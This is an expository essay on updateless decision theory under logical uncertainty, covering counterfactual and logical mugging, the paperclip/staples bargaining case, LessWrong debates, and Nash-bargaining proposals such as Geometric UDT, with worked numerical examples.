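# Updateless choice under logical uncertainty as bargaining between possible worlds

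## What does it mean to choose without updating on a logical fact?

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that picks between options, such as a person, a firm or a machine) ought to choose when it cannot be sure what will follow. The standard answer is that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. To work this out, the agent gives a probability to each way the world might be, and gives each outcome a number, called its utility, according to how much it wants that outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability under the option.

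An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before evidence comes in. When evidence arrives, the agent normally eliminates the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which is called updating. Most accounts of rational choice assume that the agent updates first and then chooses. Updateless decision theory drops that assumption. Wei Dai gave an early version of it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the later discussion also took place. An updateless agent uses its prior to pick a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what it will do for each thing it might observe or prove, and follows that policy whatever it learns. An "updateful" agent instead takes the act that looks best given everything it now knows.

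Updateless choice gets stranger when the fact the agent declines to learn from is mathematical. An agent that has not computed a digit of pi has to treat it rather like a coin toss, even though the digit isn't decided by chance. Some writers have concluded that such an agent should behave like a negotiator between the versions of itself that would exist under each answer. Their argument starts from a simpler puzzle that involves a real coin.

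### Why an agent might not want to update

Updating usually does no harm. Someone who decides at breakfast to take an umbrella only if it rains does what they would have done by looking out of the window and deciding then. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, grant that responding to what one sees is usually the best policy. Choosing a policy in advance and deciding after observing lead to different choices when somebody else's conduct depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

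A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how ordinary this can be. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. (Bob's own payments reward him for stating his true belief.) If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob understands how Alice thinks, so if she would show a low card, he can infer from her not showing one that the card is high. He then states 1 and she loses a dollar, which makes her average loss over the two possible draws 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob states 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the deal, Alice would therefore like to commit to never showing her card, even though she would want to show it after drawing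 a low one.

Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, with a starker contrast between the sums. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) asks the reader to imagine Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. Nesov rules out other considerations: the agent had never heard of the game before the toss, so it could not have promised anything; Omega will never come back; and paying changes nothing else in the agent's life.

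With dollars standing in for utility, the sums are short:

| Policy | If tails | If heads | Expected value before the toss | Expected value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both calculations are correct. They differ only in the weight they give heads, which is ½ in the first and zero in the second. The updateful agent uses the second and refuses, and it would also have received nothing if the coin had landed heads. The updateless agent uses the first and pays. Nesov notes that someone who had known about the deal in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega. The updateless agent acts as if it had signed such a contract.

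The agent that pays in counterfactual mugging already knows it has lost the gamble, so paying does not benefit it. Abram Demski points out in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that the benefit goes to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in. The claim that paying has the higher expected value therefore depends entirely on the prior. He adds that in other problems the updateless choice leaves the agent better off in the very situation it is in, and that these cases are much easier to defend.

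### The updateless rule

Number the possibilities 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let pᵢ be the prior probability of possibility i, and let Vᵢ(π) be the expected utility that policy π brings if possibility i is the true one. The updateless agent then chooses

the policy π that maximises Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ(π) = p₁V₁(π) + p₂V₂(π) + …

Each V takes the whole policy as its argument because the value in one world can depend on what the policy prescribes in another. In the mugging, Omega asks for nothing on heads, so the agent has no decision to make there. But the value on heads is $10,000 if the policy is to pay on tails, and $0 if it is to refuse.

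McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure as an algorithm. The agent computes the expected utility of adopting each possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the corresponding output. Choosing the mapping takes most of the computation but doesn't use the input, so the agent need only do it once.

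An updateless agent still observes the coin, because its policy may prescribe one act on tails and another on heads. But it keeps the weights pᵢ fixed whatever it sees. Comparing whole policies is not enough to make an agent updateless. If an agent compares them using the probabilities it holds after seeing tails, the weight on heads is zero, the paying policy scores −$100, and the agent refuses, as before. For this reason, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the term "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection".

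An agent that keeps the prior but chooses each response separately can still choose badly. Suppose it sees the result of a coin toss and must name $10 or $20. It receives the sum it names only if it would have named the same sum had the coin landed the other way. If it expects to say $10 on tails, it has good reason to say $10 on heads, and vice versa, so it can get stuck on the smaller sum. Dai's first version had this flaw. He fixed it by making the agent score entire policies, and "say $20 either way" is plainly the best of these.

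Because the agent never updates its weights, its choice depends heavily on their starting values. One reader replied to Nesov by describing No-mega, which pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega and nothing to agents that would have paid. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − q that of meeting Omega. The expected value of paying is $4,950 × (1 − q) and that of refusing is $10,000 × q, so paying is better only when q is below about 0.33. An agent with no particular reason to expect No-mega need not worry about this. But the rule can't be applied without a prior, and choosing one becomes awkward when the possibilities are mathematical.

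### Uncertainty about what calculation already settles

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an observer who knows what program a computer is running but may be unsure of its output. If the input came from a coin toss that the observer did not see, someone has to look at the coin to resolve the uncertainty. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the observer has not done the calculation, they can resolve it by thinking alone. This second kind of uncertainty, about something that logic or calculation already settles, is logical uncertainty.

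Any reasoner with limited time is uncertain about many logical facts. Take the claim that the millionth digit of pi is odd. A reasoner that has not computed the digit, and has no shortcut for guessing it, knows only that five of the ten digits are odd and that pi shows no obvious bias among them. It seems sensible for the reasoner to give the claim a probability of 50 per cent. If it gave 99 per cent without any calculation, we would have reason to distrust its methods.

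Yet standard probability theory rules out the sensible probability of one half. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is odd. Then "the digit is odd" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, in the logician's sense of "implies". The reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is odd as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, which means assigning probability 1. If the digit is even, the same argument gives probability 1 to "even" and 0 to "odd". The theory describes a reasoner that already knows every consequence of what it believes, a property that philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

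The classic argument for obeying the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. This argument also counts against the honest doubter. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats Ellery Eells's observation that a bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the customer doesn't. Someone who has worked out that the digit is even can sell the doubter, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is odd. The doubter's loss is logically certain, and it is hard to see what they did wrong other than not computing the digit.

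According to *Embedded Agency*, updating rough probabilities over mathematical statements as one proves theorems is a poor fix for this problem. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the prior contains no correct hypothesis for the updating to converge on, and the beliefs keep fluctuating.

Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, requires something weaker than full consistency. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Prices change from day to day while a slow theorem-prover issues proofs in the background. No trader whose strategy a computer can generate reasonably fast (in polynomial time) may make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A market that always overpriced odd digits would allow such profits,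 so it must eventually stop overpricing them. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n, and the price of "the nth digit is odd" likewise approaches 50 cents. Each price stays near that value until the digit is computed, then moves to zero or a dollar. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no promise about the millionth digit on any given day, and the algorithm that meets them is far too slow to use. Still, it proves that a bounded reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics in an orderly way.

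### The mugging with a digit of pi

Six months after the original puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaced the coin with a digit of pi. In this version, called logical mugging, Omega tells the agent that it has computed the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and found it to be 8, then asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have given up $100 on an even digit. For an agent that initially considers even and odd equally likely, the values are the same as in the original puzzle: the paying policy is worth +$4,950 under the prior and −$100 once the digit is known.

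The one difference from the coin toss is that the branch with the $10,000 was always impossible, because the 10,000th digit of pi could never have been odd, whereas the coin really might have landed heads. An agent following the updateless rule therefore gives a weight of ½ to a contradiction and keeps that weight even after seeing the proof. Nesov thinks this should make no difference, and he offers the puzzle to correct the intuition that a coin could go either way while a logical truth could not. Some people who accept the argument for the coin don't accept it for the digit.

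It is also less clear what Omega is predicting. Suppose the digit is odd, so Omega must work out whether the agent would have paid if it were even. An agent that calculates correctly will never find the digit to be even. Nesov's solution is for Omega to find where the agent's program computes the parity, replace the result with the opposite answer and run the rest. Wei Dai objected in the comments that the outcome would depend on how Omega chose to make the change, and asked what an agent would do if 1 were even. He allowed that a milder version avoids this problem, in which Omega predicts only what the agent would do if told that the digit is even. Anyone can find that out by running the agent's program on that message. However, this version requires an agent that takes Omega's word for the parity and doesn't check it.

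It is also unclear which beliefs the updateless agent should use as its prior. For a coin toss, the prior is whatever the agent believed before the toss. A digit of pi was never undetermined, only not yet worked out by this agent, so the prior has to be defined by how much computation the agent has done. Demski gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether some large, random-looking number is prime. He sees no natural way to decide how many of the usual primality tests the agent may apply before it fixes its policy.

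Whether the agent pays can depend on how much it has computed before evaluating the policy. Say the number has a hundred digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it is not prime and otherwise pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid. About one hundred-digit number in 230 is prime, so an agent that knows only the number's length values the paying policy at roughly −$56 and refuses. If it first checks that neither 2 nor 3 divides the number, the chance of a prime triples, the same policy is worth about +$32, and it pays. If it runs a full test and finds that the number is not prime, the policy is worth −$100.

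Wherever the line falls, the facts beyond it leave the agent with a set of logical possibilities, which are ways the mathematics might be as far as the agent could tell from its starting point. All but one of them are impossible. The agent's counterpart in each possibility is the agent as it would be if that possibility were true. In logical mugging, the agent has two counterparts. One finds that the digit is even and is asked for $100, and the other finds that it is odd and receives $10,000 if the first would pay.

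## Why would ignoring a logical fact set an agent's counterparts against one another?

The two counterparts in logical mugging have reason to want different policies, since one bears the cost of paying and the other gets the benefit. They can't go their separate ways, because the agent picks a single policy for both of them. The case for treating them as parties to a bargain runs like this:

1. An updateless agent chooses one policy, and all its counterparts follow it. The policy may prescribe different acts for them, but no counterpart can swap it for another.
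2. Some policies help one counterpart at another's expense.
3. Choosing between such policies therefore fixes a rate of exchange, meaning how large a loss in one logical possibility the agent accepts for a given gain in another.
4. The agent has set aside the evidence that would settle the rate, and the prior it falls back on depends on where its calculations happened to stop.
5. The choice therefore resembles dividing gains among parties with conflicting interests, and the agent should make it with a rule for bargaining and not with a fixed prior.

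Anyone who accepts updateless choice should grant the first three premises. The rate of exchange follows by arithmetic. If w is the weight on an odd digit, paying has the higher expected value when 10,000w > 100(1 − w), or w > 1/101. An agent that pays therefore values a dollar on the odd side at no less than a cent on the even side, and an agent that refuses values it at a cent or less.

The fourth premise is a little more contentious. An agent that used the digit would set w to zero. An updateless agent by definition doesn't use it, so w has to come from somewhere else. Dai's founding post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, calls logical uncertainty an open problem and assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the beliefs. Where the agent stops calculating can change its choice, as with the hundred-digit number, though someone might still hope to find a principled stopping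 point.

The fifth premise introduces bargaining, and it doesn't follow from the other four. An agent could accept those four and keep its honest prior, the probabilities it actually assigns at its starting standpoint. It would then give each parity a probability of one half and have nothing to negotiate. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, describes the alternative, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and a LessWrong contributor called Diffractor. The agent splits its prior into hypotheses, each a possibility or group of possibilities that bargains as a single party. The hypotheses then reach an agreement by a method such as Nash's bargaining solution. This agreement determines their weights, so a fair coin might not get 50–50.

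Demski wants this so that an agent's choice can depend on how much is at stake in total. He imagines Omega returning every week, forever, with the same digit of pi. Under a fixed prior, the gains and losses grow in proportion, so an agent that pays once pays every week. Parties to a bargain might agree to the trade once without agreeing to repeat it indefinitely. Demski concedes that a single mugging doesn't fit the bargaining picture well, because the counterpart that pays gets nothing in return.

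The fifth premise also assumes that a counterpart in an impossible world can take part in a bargain at all. Most of the early debate, which began with a case involving two agents, was about this assumption.

### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, asks the reader to imagine waking up as a paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. Omega explains that it calculated the millionth digit of pi, found it to be odd, and therefore put the paperclip maximiser in charge of a universe it made that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put a staples maximiser in charge of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The paperclip maximiser checks and confirms that the digit is odd.

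A staples maximiser then asks for control of the universe. It argues that the paperclip maximiser, before it knew the digit, would have wanted to commit both of them to a swap.

| What the agent in charge does | If the digit is odd (paperclip maximiser in charge) | If the digit is even (staples maximiser in charge) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps control | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples |
| Hands over control | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

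For a paperclip maximiser that assigns probability ½ to each parity, keeping control is worth ½ × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips and a mutual swap is worth ½ × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹, which is ten billion times as many. The calculation is the same for the staples maximiser, with staples in place of paperclips. But for a paperclip maximiser that knows the digit is odd, keeping control is worth 10¹⁰ paperclips and handing it over is worth none.

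There are two conflicts here. The first is between the two maximisers, which exist side by side and want different things, an ordinary reason to bargain. The second is between the paperclip maximiser and its counterpart in the even world, because only the counterpart would get any paperclips from the swap. In the actual world, the swap produces an enormous number of staples.

Dai doesn't say who is right. If the staples maximiser is, then agents should honour deals they would have made if they hadn't known some logical fact, and Dai asks whether this applies even to the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximiser is wrong, he asks whether the paperclip maximiser should also have turned down the swap before it knew the digit. That is hard to believe, since the swap looked ten billion times better then.

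He also gives a more practical version, in which two people are negotiating over the goals of an AI they are building together. They don't know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of their goals, and Dai counts these as logical facts. They could agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions. They could instead program in both functions separately and let the AI set the weights with a formal bargaining rule once it knows more. Or they could follow the staples maximiser's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

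An example with invented numbers shows the dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben's AI has 100 units of resources. In one logical possibility, each unit brings Ann 2 units of utility or Ben 1. In the other, it brings Ann 1 or Ben 2. If they fix equal weights in advance, the AI spends everything on whoever gains more per unit, who gets 200 units of utility while the other gets nothing. If the AI waits and then splits the resources evenly, the lucky one gets 100 and the unlucky one 50. If the two possibilities are equally likely, Ann and Ben each expect 100 from fixed weights and 75 from the later split, so they should both choose fixed weights if they care only about expected utility. But once the AI learns which possibility is true, one of them will have nothing and will probably feel that the weights were wrong. Dai expects weights that people choose now to look wrong in much the same way.

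One reader saw the same problem in a single person with conflicting values. Such a person might normally combine the values into a weighted average, but Dai's case suggests keeping them separate until the person knows more of the logical facts. Another reader replied that this was the safe default anyway, since it takes little effort to keep information that may turn out to matter.

### Writing a program that will face the mugging

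In the discussion of Dai's case, a contributor who goes by cousin_it argued that an agent should pay in logical mugging, and treated the two problems as equivalent. A week later cousin_it set the argument out again in *Should Logical Probabilities Be Updateless Too?* (2012). It has six steps:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing, that is, what it would have bound itself to do if it had had the chance.
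2. We can model precommitting as writing a successor program that will make the later decision.
3. Suppose an AI has to write a program, P, that will face a logical mugging over the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute the digit, but P will be able to. The AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
4. Only one thing about P matters, namely whether it pays when Omega asks. The AI is therefore choosing a single bit.
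5. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An AI that gives each parity one half accepts that bet. So, by the first step, an agent that faces the mugging without having written any successor should pay as well, even if it has already computed the digit.

cousin_it found this conclusion startling. It seems to require a "logical prior" over mathematical statements that the agent never revises. From P's point of view, paying because the digit is even is like paying because 2 + 2 = 4. In the original thread, cousin_it even wondered whether the argument showed only that it is odd to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities at all.

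The argument relies heavily on its first step, which has only conditional support. When a reader asked whether anyone had proved that agents do best by acting as they would have precommitted, another answered that no such proof could cover every case, since a universe might punish agents for precommitting. The relevant theorems would be about "tiling", which here means that an agent free to rewrite itself would keep its decision procedure. In 2024, Demski knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory and called the idea a conjecture. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic tiling results in *Understanding Trust* (2025) for agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless versions. These results hold under particular conditions, so they don't justify the first step in every case.

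Nesov objected to the fourth step. He said that P can compute the digit, so the AI could write a program that does one thing if the digit is even and another if it is odd, which would take more than one bit to specify. cousin_it at first thought this refuted the argument. But Tyrrell McAllister pointed out that Omega asks for money only on one parity, so P can infer the parity from the request. A program that pays "if asked and the digit is even" is therefore equivalent to one that pays if asked. cousin_it then took back the concession. Nesov agreed that there was only one bit to choose, and said that it should be "don't cooperate". After that, he and cousin_it disagreed only about what the choice was worth.

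The bet in the fifth step raises the earlier problem of what Omega is predicting when the digit is odd. Logic alone doesn't settle this, because anything follows from a falsehood, so "if the digit is even, P pays" and "if the digit is even, P doesn't pay" can both be proved. Building on a reader's suggestion, cousin_it proposed that Omega should use whichever statement has the shorter proof. If P's code plainly tells it to pay when asked, the first statement has a short proof, while any proof of the second has to include the computation of the digit. One objection was that an agent might then lose out just because the digit had a short proof. A reply was that a logical fact may work as a coin only when it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. This would exclude 1 + 1 = 2, since an agent would have worked that out before it precommitted to anything.

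### Whether an impossible counterpart has a claim

Nesov treated the digit like the coin in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, but he distinguished them in the 2012 thread. When an updateless agent sees a coin land tails, it learns which world it is in. The heads world stays on its list of worlds, with the same value as before. When the agent computes a digit of pi, it can learn which worlds belong on the list. The world where the digit has the other parity doesn't exist, so nothing that happens there has any value, and a counterpart there has no claim on the agent.

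He also argued that agents in different worlds who want to coordinate need to set aside knowledge that differs between them, such as how a coin landed, but can use everything they share. Anyone who computes the millionth digit of pi gets the same answer, so the two maximisers can use the digit to settle their joint policy, and that policy will favour the only possible world. The staples maximiser has nothing to offer in return, so the paperclip maximiser should "take the whole pie".

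Dai responded by asking what happens if Omega describes the set-up before the agent knows the digit, and offers to replace the agent with one that will later hand over control. Accepting is then worth 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips and declining 5 × 10⁹. An agent that thinks it should keep full control later would apparently accept now, and so discard the theory it was using.

Nesov said this had left him confused about the problem. He described it again as a game between a winner, who gets to decide because of the digit, and a loser. The winner can give the loser 10²⁰ or keep 10¹⁰. Players who don't know which they are would do better to agree that winners give. Players who do know can't reach that agreement, because the winner has nothing to gain from it. So learning the digit seems to make the game worse for a player whatever the digit is, and Nesov thought that couldn't be right. He suggested counting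 four agents instead of two, by adding to the possible winner and loser an impossible pair who know that they are impossible but can still reason. The four would choose a policy without using the digit, and then each would follow that policy using what it knows.

Later in the thread he changed his mind again. He said the large prize had only ever been available from a winner who didn't know it had won. In his view, learning the digit makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, and the prize's disappearance isn't paradoxical. He then added an edit saying he had changed his mind back.

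Two farmers who don't know whose field will flood can sensibly agree to share their harvests, but once the flood has come, the farmer with the dry field has no selfish reason to make that agreement. Nesov's second thoughts correctly describe what informed, self-interested players do, while Dai's question correctly describes what players would want their later selves to do before they are informed. Unlike the farmers, the maximisers never made an agreement, so the dispute is over whether one they would have made should bind them anyway. Under updateless decision theory, it does when the uncertainty is about a coin.

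Nesov's objection treats the digit differently from the coin on the grounds that the heads world exists and the odd-digit world does not. That works if the heads world still exists after the coin lands tails. If there is only one real world, the heads world doesn't exist either, and the objection would also count against paying in the original coin version. The even and odd worlds are also symmetrical in that each looks impossible from inside the other, as cousin_it accepted in the later discussion. An agent at its starting standpoint can't tell which of its counterparts is entitled to dismiss the other.

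Others tried to justify paying without counting the interests of impossible counterparts. One of them, cousin_it, observed that about half of all logical coins fall each way, so an agent that might face many such muggings does well to pay in all of them. Nesov objected that this would be "breaking out" of the thought experiment to coordinate with players in other ones. The two eventually agreed that cooperation is right to the extent that nobody can isolate this mugging from its other possible instances. One reader of cousin_it's post went further and supposed that such games take place in vast numbers of universes, with the roles reversed in almost exactly half. A paperclip maximiser that cooperates would then gain real paperclips in other universes, and the case for cooperating would not depend on logical uncertainty.

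Dai had proposed a different solution in the comments on Nesov's 2009 post. It relies on Nesov's idea that Omega predicts the agent by altering its code. An agent that sees its own parity check return "even" can't be sure whether the digit is even or the agent is the altered copy inside Omega's prediction. It can therefore pay while believing that the digit's parity could not have been different.

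These replies support paying, but they do little to help the bargaining argument. If the beneficiaries are real agents in other games, then how often each parity comes up is a fact about those games, and the agent can set its weights by that frequency. Evidence would then determine the rate of exchange, whereas the bargaining argument requires a case where there is no such frequency to use.

### Weights as a measure of caring

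Whether the heads world still exists, and what it would mean to give it a weight of one half, are questions about probability in general. Dai described four options in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). A probability might express a belief about which possible world is real. If all possible worlds are real, it might express a belief about which one we are in, or measure how much we care about each. It might also measure how real each world is.

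The last reading sounds strange, but expected utility is calculated the same way whether the weights represent belief or concern. Dai leaned towards it because of a problem that all four readings share. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior seems to contain some information. The universal distribution, for instance, treats the history of the world as the output of a general-purpose computer running a random program, so its probabilities depend on which computer one chooses. It would be odd to hold arbitrary beliefs before seeing any evidence, but arbitrary values are easier to accept because people are generally allowed to care about what they like.

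A reader asked why people shouldn't then care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people also care about the other worlds and want to make them better, so they don't do this, just as they don't rewrite their utility function to give everything infinite utility. *What Does "Probability" Really Mean?* (2022) still describes the caring interpretation as one that many people seem to prefer, although its author has reservations.

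Under this interpretation, Nesov's objection in the digit-of-pi case is a statement about his values. A participant in the 2012 thread took his earlier remarks to mean that he gave zero weight to worlds in which mathematics doesn't work sensibly. An agent with different concerns could still care about the world with an odd digit after proving that the digit is even. Even if it cared about that world only a fiftieth as much as about the actual one, it would count the $10,000 as $200 and pay.

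Dai's interpretation is hard to apply to logical uncertainty because it starts from the idea that all *possible* worlds are real, and a world with the wrong digit of pi isn't possible. For a similar reason, one commenter on *Should Logical Probabilities Be Updateless Too?* called a prior over mathematical statements a "type error". Statements describe structures, and an agent can care about structures, including abstract ones, but not about the statements themselves. If no structure has an odd digit at the relevant place in pi, the agent has no such structure to care about.

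The other difficulty is that the weights are guesses by an agent that stopped calculating early. An agent gives an odd digit a weight of one half because it hasn't calculated the digit, not because it likes odd digits. With the hundred-digit number, it would be strange for an agent to care three times as much about the world where the number is prime because it had done two short divisions.

The difference affects whether there is anything to bargain about. A parent who cares equally about two children can weigh their interests without having them negotiate. Similarly, an agent whose weights really expressed how much it cared about each possible world could maximise the weighted sum without bargaining. So the caring interpretation, if it works, explains why no evidence could settle the rate of exchange, but it removes the reason to settle it by bargaining.

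Demski draws a similar distinction when discussing *Geometric UDT* (2025), his later proposal for a rule of this kind. His example is a machine that gives equal weight to two accounts of what people value, one favouring rainbows and the other puppies. If an even mixture best describes our preferences, he agrees that the machine should maximise rainbows. If the equal weights only express uncertainty about our true values, he thinks the machine would ideally maximise whichever of the two we truly value. He thinks a bargain between the accounts comes close to this, provided that the machine can learn which account is true.

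*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) examines a parallel idea for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. The bargaining parties there are also rival answers to a question, and at most one of them may be right. It is stranger to treat a logical possibility as a negotiator than a moral theory, since a moral theory at least applies to the actual world. But an agent that doesn't trust the exact probabilities in its logical prior, and doesn't regard them as its values either, has some reason to look for a rule that relies on them less.

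## What would a Nash bargain between logical possibilities choose?

Writers who want to settle the trade-off by bargaining usually borrow a rule from economics. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in several ways and can each refuse. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack can trade belongings, and each item has a utility for each of them. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat but keeps his box, and Jack gives Bill his pen, toy and knife but keeps his hat. Bill gives up items worth 8 to him for items worth 20, a gain of 12, and Jack gives up items worth 4 to him for items worth 9, a gain of 5.

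The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so the total gain would be higher if Bill kept it (14 + 4 = 18) than if Jack got it (12 + 5 = 17). But Nash treats the units of each man's utility as arbitrary. The numbers only summarise what a person would choose, including which gambles he would take, and doubling all of Jack's numbers would describe the same preferences. So the 2 and the 1 don't show that Bill wants the ball more. Nash multiplies the gains instead of adding them, which favours giving Jack the ball, because 12 × 5 = 60 is more than 14 × 4 = 56.

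### Nash's axioms and the product

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes on offer, each written as a list of the parties' utilities, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain. (Negotiators call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.) A party's gain is its expected utility under an agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. If two parties have utilities u₁ and u₂, and would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, the Nash solution is the outcome that maximises

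(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among outcomes that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. That restriction matters because two losses also multiply to a positive number. Further parties each add a factor to the product.

Nash derived this formula from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the modern list of four:

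1. Pareto optimality: no other available outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's side, all parties gain equally.
3. Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility doesn't change which agreement the rule selects.
4. Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the selected one remains, the rule still selects it.

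Nash did not number the third condition, because he had built it into his account of utility. In Kıbrıs's example of it, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. Nash's rule sets the tariff at one half, and doubling all the Union's payoffs doesn't change it. Nash defended the fourth condition by imagining two people who would agree on some outcome from a large set. They should be willing to promise to consider only a smaller set that contains that outcome, and the promise shouldn't change which outcome they choose.

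The theorem is that only the product rule meets all four conditions, provided the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes, as when a couple tosses a coin to choose between the park and the cinema.

Nash meant his solution to predict what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would agree on. Kıbrıs contrasts this with using the solution to recommend a settlement, as an arbitrator might. Only the second use suits logical possibilities, since all but one of the counterparts are impossible and no talks take place.

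### Geometric UDT

Demski's Geometric UDT puts hypotheses in the place of Nash's bargainers and makes the updateful policy the disagreement point. Write Vᵢ(π) for the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis i is true, and π₀ for the updateful policy. The agent follows

the policy π that maximises [V₁(π) − V₁(π₀)] × [V₂(π) − V₂(π₀)] × …

among policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than π₀ does. It does this once, at its starting standpoint, and doesn't renegotiate after it has learned which hypothesis is true. Demski compares the result to hypotheses trading away some of what they would have controlled under the updateful policy in return for consideration from the others. An ordinary updateless agent can ignore a hypothesis completely if the others have more at stake. A Geometric UDT agent can't, because each hypothesis is sure of at least what updateful choice would have given it.

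In this basic version, the honest prior affects the product only through the disagreement point and the expectations within each hypothesis. Demski also allows a version that weights the hypotheses by their probabilities. The standard method in bargaining theory is to raise each party's gain to the power of that party's weight, which gives likelier hypotheses more influence. Weighting also prevents a hypothesis from gaining influence just because someone has described it as two.

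The "geometric" in the name comes from Scott Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality, which replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean in many decisions. Maximising a product of gains is the same as maximising their geometric mean, or the average of their logarithms. Each further unit adds less to the logarithm as a party's gain grows, so the rule tends to spread gains across the parties. Demski says the connection to Garrabrant's work is rather weak. Garrabrant is willing to give up one of the standard axioms of expected utility, whereas Demski maintains that his agent still counts as maximising expected utility, but with weights that differ from its honest prior.

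### A digit of pi with favours in both directions

A small extension of logical mugging makes a trade between the hypotheses possible. The figures are invented for illustration and don't come from Demski or Nash.

A predictor has computed a digit of pi that the agent considers equally likely to be even or odd. If the digit is even, the agent may give up any amount from 0 to 100, and the odd counterpart gets 10 for every 1 that the even counterpart would give up. If the digit is odd, the agent may again give up anything from 0 to 100, but the even counterpart gets only 1.5 for every 1. A policy is then a pair of numbers between 0 and 1: x is the fraction of the 100 that the agent gives up on even, and y is the fraction it gives up on odd. The utilities are

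- if the digit is even: 150y − 100x
- if the digit is odd: 1,000x − 100y

An updateful agent gives up nothing in either case, because its gift could only benefit a counterpart in a possibility it has already ruled out. The disagreement point is therefore (0, 0), and the two expressions are also the gains relative to that point.

Expected utility under the honest prior is half the sum of the two expressions, or 450x + 25y. This rises with both x and y, so the ordinary updateless agent gives up everything on both sides. The even counterpart then gains 50 and the odd one gains 900.

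The Nash solution gives the even counterpart rather more. It maximises the product of the two gains, so a small change in policy is worth making if it raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. If the even counterpart keeps 1 unit more, starting from x = y = 1, its gain rises by 2 per cent, from 50 to 51, while the odd counterpart's falls by about 1.1 per cent, from 900 to 890. So the even counterpart should hold something back. At x = 0.8, the gains are 70 and 700, and moving one more unit would change each by about 1.4 per cent, so changing x further would not help. Lowering y would not help either, since the odd counterpart's gift lowers its own gain by a tiny percentage and raises the even counterpart's by a much larger one.

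Algebra gives the same result. With y = 1, the product is (150 − 100x)(1,000x − 100) = −100,000x² + 160,000x − 15,000, which peaks at x = 160,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.8. It equals 49,000 there, compared with 45,000 at x = 1.

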